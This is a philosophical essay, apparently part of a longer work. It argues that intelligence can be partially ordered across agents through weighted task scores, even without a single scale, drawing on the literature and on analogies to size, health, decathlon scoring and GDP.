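The argument closest to Kelly's is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. It could refer to height, volume, weight, or even "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Since there are infinitely many such measures, and people who predict large machines never say which one they mean, Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that the prediction isn't even wrong. They add that any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others. But a cargo ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any human,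 so the argument must be flawed.

Their joke measure of size also shows that we can reject a measure without knowing the correct one. With natural logarithms and lengths in metres, a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.9 metres around scores −0.30, and a statue 3 metres tall and 0.95 metres around scores −0.46, so the person comes out larger. In centimetres, the statue comes out larger. We can reject the version in metres because it ranks the statue lower although the statue is both taller and wider. A reasonable measure of intelligence should likewise never lower an agent's rank for doing better at one task and no worse at the rest. Dhar and colleagues' proposed formula for generality fails this test.

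Several of the other arguments are just as easy to recognise:

- Biologists don't fully understand how an embryo grows into an adult, so nobody can build anything larger than an adult. But shipbuilders never needed to know how babies grow, and engineers may not need a complete theory of the brain to build a capable machine.
- Humans can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders, so they can already be any size. People sometimes argue similarly that human intelligence is universal because we can use tools and work together. This doesn't show that one person can match a machine.
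- Our ancestors had good reason to fear large creatures, so the belief in large machines comes from evolution and must be false. Where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true.
- A human and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone. This is true, but the cargo ship is still larger than the human.

The last of these also shows how intelligence differs from size. Adding a person to a ship always adds weight, but adding a person to a chess program can make it play worse if the person overrules its best moves.

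A more important difference is that measures of size mostly agree. If an object doubles in height and keeps its shape, its volume becomes eight times as large, and its weight does too if the material stays the same. There are exceptions, such as lamp posts, which Garfinkel and colleagues describe as exceeding human size only "in narrow dimensions". Such exceptions are much more common among minds of different kinds. A chess program, for example, exceeds human ability only in a narrow respect.

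We also know from cargo ships that something can exceed a person in every dimension of size. The parody gives no reason to think a machine could do the same in every dimension of thought. It refutes the claim that the comparison is meaningless, but trade-offs between abilities might still prevent anyone from building such a machine.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Unlike Kelly, they keep the idea of general intelligence, which they define as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They deny only that we can reduce this ability to one quantity without arbitrary choices.

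Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that sorts all thinking into types of task, gives each type a weight, and combines a system's scores into one number, perhaps with a penalty for serious weaknesses. The result might be an intelligence of 3.56. They think there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are probably right about the numbers, but two models can give different numbers and still put the same agent ahead, just as the warmer of two rooms has the higher temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. They themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", a comparison between agents that doesn't depend on choosing between Model X and Model Y.

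They also question why humans should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell. We learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, and we can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. Judging a self-driving car's intelligence by how well it plays chess would be as unfair as judging ours by how well we cope in the sea.

It is unclear which abilities belong together. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing but seems to have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. Yet if we leave vision out of general intelligence, we exclude a large part of what brains do and of what AI researchers have tried to build.

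Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine abilities in ways that seem strange to us. They borrow the term "savant system" from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses it for an AI that is far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. Some people with serious cognitive disabilities can instantly name the weekday of any date over decades or even centuries. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against the stereotype that links this pattern with autism, but they see the pattern as a reason to doubt that great ability in one area always comes with great ability in others.

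Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss pictures that researchers have altered to fool image-recognition programs. The changes are too small for people to notice, but a program may then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics say this proves that the program never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments in which programs that made such errors were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people couldn't see. People make odd visual errors too, but nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

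They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, and that success on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has a broad range of human abilities.

The conclusion about failure seems right, although a failure can matter a great deal to someone who needs that task done. The conclusion about success is too strong if it means that we can learn nothing about other abilities from one test. In the studies of language models, scores on different benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.7, so a high score on one is a reason to expect fairly high scores on others like it. It is a much weaker reason to expect success at a task unlike any of the benchmarks.

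They would also like to drop the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. But the best-known definitions of superintelligence don't require a scale. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is dominance over every human. Nick Bostrom's definition requires performance far above ours in virtually all domains of interest, which is dominance with a few exceptions.

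Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially do need a scale, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out. Even a complete ranking would not be enough. Geologists can rank minerals by which one scratches which, but they can't work out from that ranking alone whether diamond is twice as hard as quartz. Kelly's case is stronger here than in his argument about meaning, because he says nobody could show him a measure on which AI's intelligence was doubling at regular intervals.

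### Intelligence as a disposition

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. Philosophers also call fragility a disposition, because a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen.

Barack and Jaegle think most researchers assume that intelligence is *individual* (it belongs to an agent alone), *general* (it covers tasks in any context), and *commensurable* (one scale can measure every agent). They reject all three assumptions.

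Barack and Jaegle imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease to show that intelligence isn't individual. Otto wants to reach a museum in Manhattan, and the regular grid of streets helps him get there after many wrong turns. Notto has a notebook of directions and arrives much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone while hiking in the woods, where there is no grid, and can't find his way back to his car. They conclude that the disposition to navigate belongs to a man together with his surroundings. They compare this with a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only together.

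They recognise that a disposition can depend on things that aren't part of whatever has it. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, for example, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They therefore count something as part of an agent only if the agent needs it for some types of task and not for others. This excludes oxygen, which Otto needs for everything he does, but includes the street grid, which he needs only for some tasks.

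A tennis champion is still a better player than the rest of us when the courts are closed, yet this rule would make the court part of what makes her good at tennis. It seems simpler to say that the disposition is hers and that a court is one of the conditions for showing it, just as a blow is a condition for glass to show that it is fragile. We have to specify the conditions before comparing two players, but that is part of specifying the task.

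They argue against generality on the grounds that a collection of tests measures only one particular task, getting a high total on that collection. They conclude that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. Someone might object that a system could become better than the smartest human at everything people do today. They reply that such a system would exist only in a changed world, where humans would use it as part of their surroundings. This closely resembles the parody's point that a human and a machine together are larger than the machine. An employer could still ask whether the system does a job better than a person working without it.

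Barack and Jaegle argue against commensurability by comparing Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Stone Age, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred has mastered one of the hardest skills of his time and invented new techniques. George is often inattentive, but he produces far better tools than Fred. George would beat Fred on any modern aptitude test, but he would do badly on a test of foraging or of bargaining with Fred's neighbours.

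Raising both men in George's world wouldn't give a neutral comparison either. Fred succeeded partly because he could obey a master for years and had very fine control of his hands. Those traits might not help him in George's world, though his tolerance of failure might.

This shows that Fred and George may have no overall order, but some other pairs of agents can still be ranked. Barack and Jaegle accept that Otto is more intelligent with a notebook than without one, once we have a measure of navigation. In another of their examples, one agent scores 1.0 on the first of two tests and 0 on the second, while a second agent scores 0.5 on both. Which agent ranks higher depends on the weight given to each test, but an agent that scores 0.4 on both would rank below the one that scores 0.5 on both under any weights.

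Barack and Jaegle mention this kind of comparison themselves. They write that agents may have no linear order because performance has several dimensions, but that we can still compare them on one dimension, or on all of them once we choose how to combine the results. Their view therefore leaves room for meaningful comparisons of intelligence.

A concept can also be useful without a strict definition. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed, and responsive to past experience. He admits that "often enough" is vague, and would set the threshold by what helps scientists explain and classify behaviour. A program that can only recognise objects falls below it. Some cases will be borderline, but we don't need a scale to see that other systems are clearly above or below the threshold.

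### Rankings that leave some pairs unranked

We can therefore deny that there is a single scale and still say that some agents are more intelligent than others. The ranking we get is a partial order, like the ranking by sets of tools, except that here we compare results. To state it exactly, we choose a list of tasks and a set *W* of reasonable weightings. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores of agents A and B on task *i*, and wᵢ the weight of that task. Then A ranks at least as high as B if

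Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ ≥ Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ for every weighting in *W*,

and it ranks higher if its total is also strictly greater under at least one of them. If some reasonable weightings favour A and others favour B, the two are unranked.

If *W* contains every possible weighting, A ranks above B only when it dominates B. If *W* contains just one weighting, every pair is either ranked or tied. The interesting cases are in between. Suppose, with invented scores, that a human beats a chimpanzee by 30 points on each of four kinds of task, and the chimpanzee wins by 10 points on a fifth, working memory. Neither dominates the other. If working memory has weight *w*, the human's lead is

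30(1 − *w*) − 10*w* = 30 − 40*w*.

The chimpanzee ranks higher than the human only if working memory counts for more than 75% of the total. People who disagree about the weights can still agree that the human ranks higher, as long as they all give working memory less than 75%.

This ranking can't be circular. If A has a higher total than B under every reasonable weighting, and B has a higher total than C under every reasonable weighting, then A also has a higher total than C. A ranking based on who beats whom can be circular. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, who beats one who always chooses paper, who beats the first. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) mentions a similar problem in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other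 wins if they differ. Ratings in this game are inconsistent for some sets of players. Even so, one can construct a partial order for all players that are simple programs with a fixed number of internal states.

Mathematicians can also extend a partial ranking to cover every pair of agents. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) does this for agents that make no random choices, by treating each environment as a voter that picks the agent earning more reward in it. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are multiplied by 10,000.

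The voters are environments, and there are infinitely many of them, so we can't count the votes. An *ultrafilter* is a rule for deciding which groups of voters are large enough to win. It always picks exactly one of three groups: the environments where A does better, those where B does better, and those where they tie. The resulting ranking is consistent.

But different ultrafilters can give opposite results. Some let a single environment decide every comparison. Mathematicians can prove that others exist, but can't give an explicit example. The method shows that a complete ranking of agents is possible, but it requires choosing an ultrafilter, which seems no less arbitrary than choosing a reference machine for universal intelligence.

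### Health, athletic ability and GDP

We often use partial orders without noticing. A woman who has fully recovered from pneumonia is healthier than she was in hospital, and a doctor can say so without deciding how much lungs matter compared with knees. There may be no answer to whether a man with mild asthma is healthier than a man with a bad back, but we still treat health as a meaningful concept.

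Health can also depend on the environment. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, which helps them only where malaria occurs.

Decathlon scoring shows how a ranking of athletic ability can depend on the weights officials choose. At the 1984 Olympics, Daley Thompson finished one point short of Jürgen Hingsen's world record. Officials later re-examined the photograph of his hurdles race and gave him the missing point, tying the record. New scoring tables then valued his performance at 8,847 points and Hingsen's at 8,832, so Thompson held the record alone. The new tables separated two nearly equal athletes, but either would beat an ordinary office worker under any table that gives more points for better results.

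GDP works the same way. Suppose one country produces 100 tonnes of wheat and 20 machines, and another produces 60 tonnes and 40 machines. If a machine costs as much as a tonne of wheat, the first country is ahead by 120 to 100. If a machine costs three times as much, the second is ahead by 180 to 160. A third country that produces 40 tonnes and 10 machines comes last at any prices. Economists can check whether a ranking is robust by repeating the calculation with each country's own prices.

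Intelligence is harder to compare than decathlon performance, economic output or health. The decathlon has a rulebook and GDP has market prices, so each has an agreed source for weighting its components. Doctors have no official table of weights for health, but they largely agree on what hearts and lungs are supposed to do. People agree much less about what minds are supposed to do, especially the minds of machines.

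### Who decides which weightings are reasonable

A critic can object that the word "reasonable" brings the choice of tasks back in. Someone who wants humans to rank highest can call it unreasonable to give much weight to remembering acorns. Someone who wants to avoid every comparison can count all weightings as reasonable and add strange tasks until no agent dominates any other. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another when every computable environment counts.

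The objection is correct, and calling some weightings reasonable can't make the ranking independent of tasks. But the ranking may still be informative. We can report how extreme a weighting would have to be to reverse the order, and let readers judge how much confidence each comparison deserves, instead of deciding which weightings are reasonable. In the example above, the chimpanzee overtakes the human only when working memory gets more than 75% of the weight.

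This works best when everyone accepts the list of tasks. A new kind of task may change the order, and Kelly expects us to discover many. A few new tasks could easily change the order of two language models with similar scores, but they are much less likely to put a chess program above a human, because the program fails at nearly everything except chess.

A purpose can also narrow the range of weights. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) begins with ratings of how important each capability is to a particular work activity. If *r* is the rating of a capability, its weight is

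*w* = r^s ÷ (the sum of r^s over all capabilities),

where a higher *s* puts more of the weight on the most important capabilities. Suppose an activity needs only planning, rated 4, and arithmetic, rated 2. With *s* = 1, their weights are 67% and 33%. With *s* = 2, they are 80% and 20%.

The method then combines a system's capabilities using the same family of means that Fourati used, so a second number controls how far strengths make up for weaknesses. The job doesn't determine either number exactly, but an employer can try several values of each. If one system comes out ahead every time, the employer has a good reason to choose it for that job. If the ranking changes, the employer needs to find out more about the job, because asking which system is more intelligent won't help.
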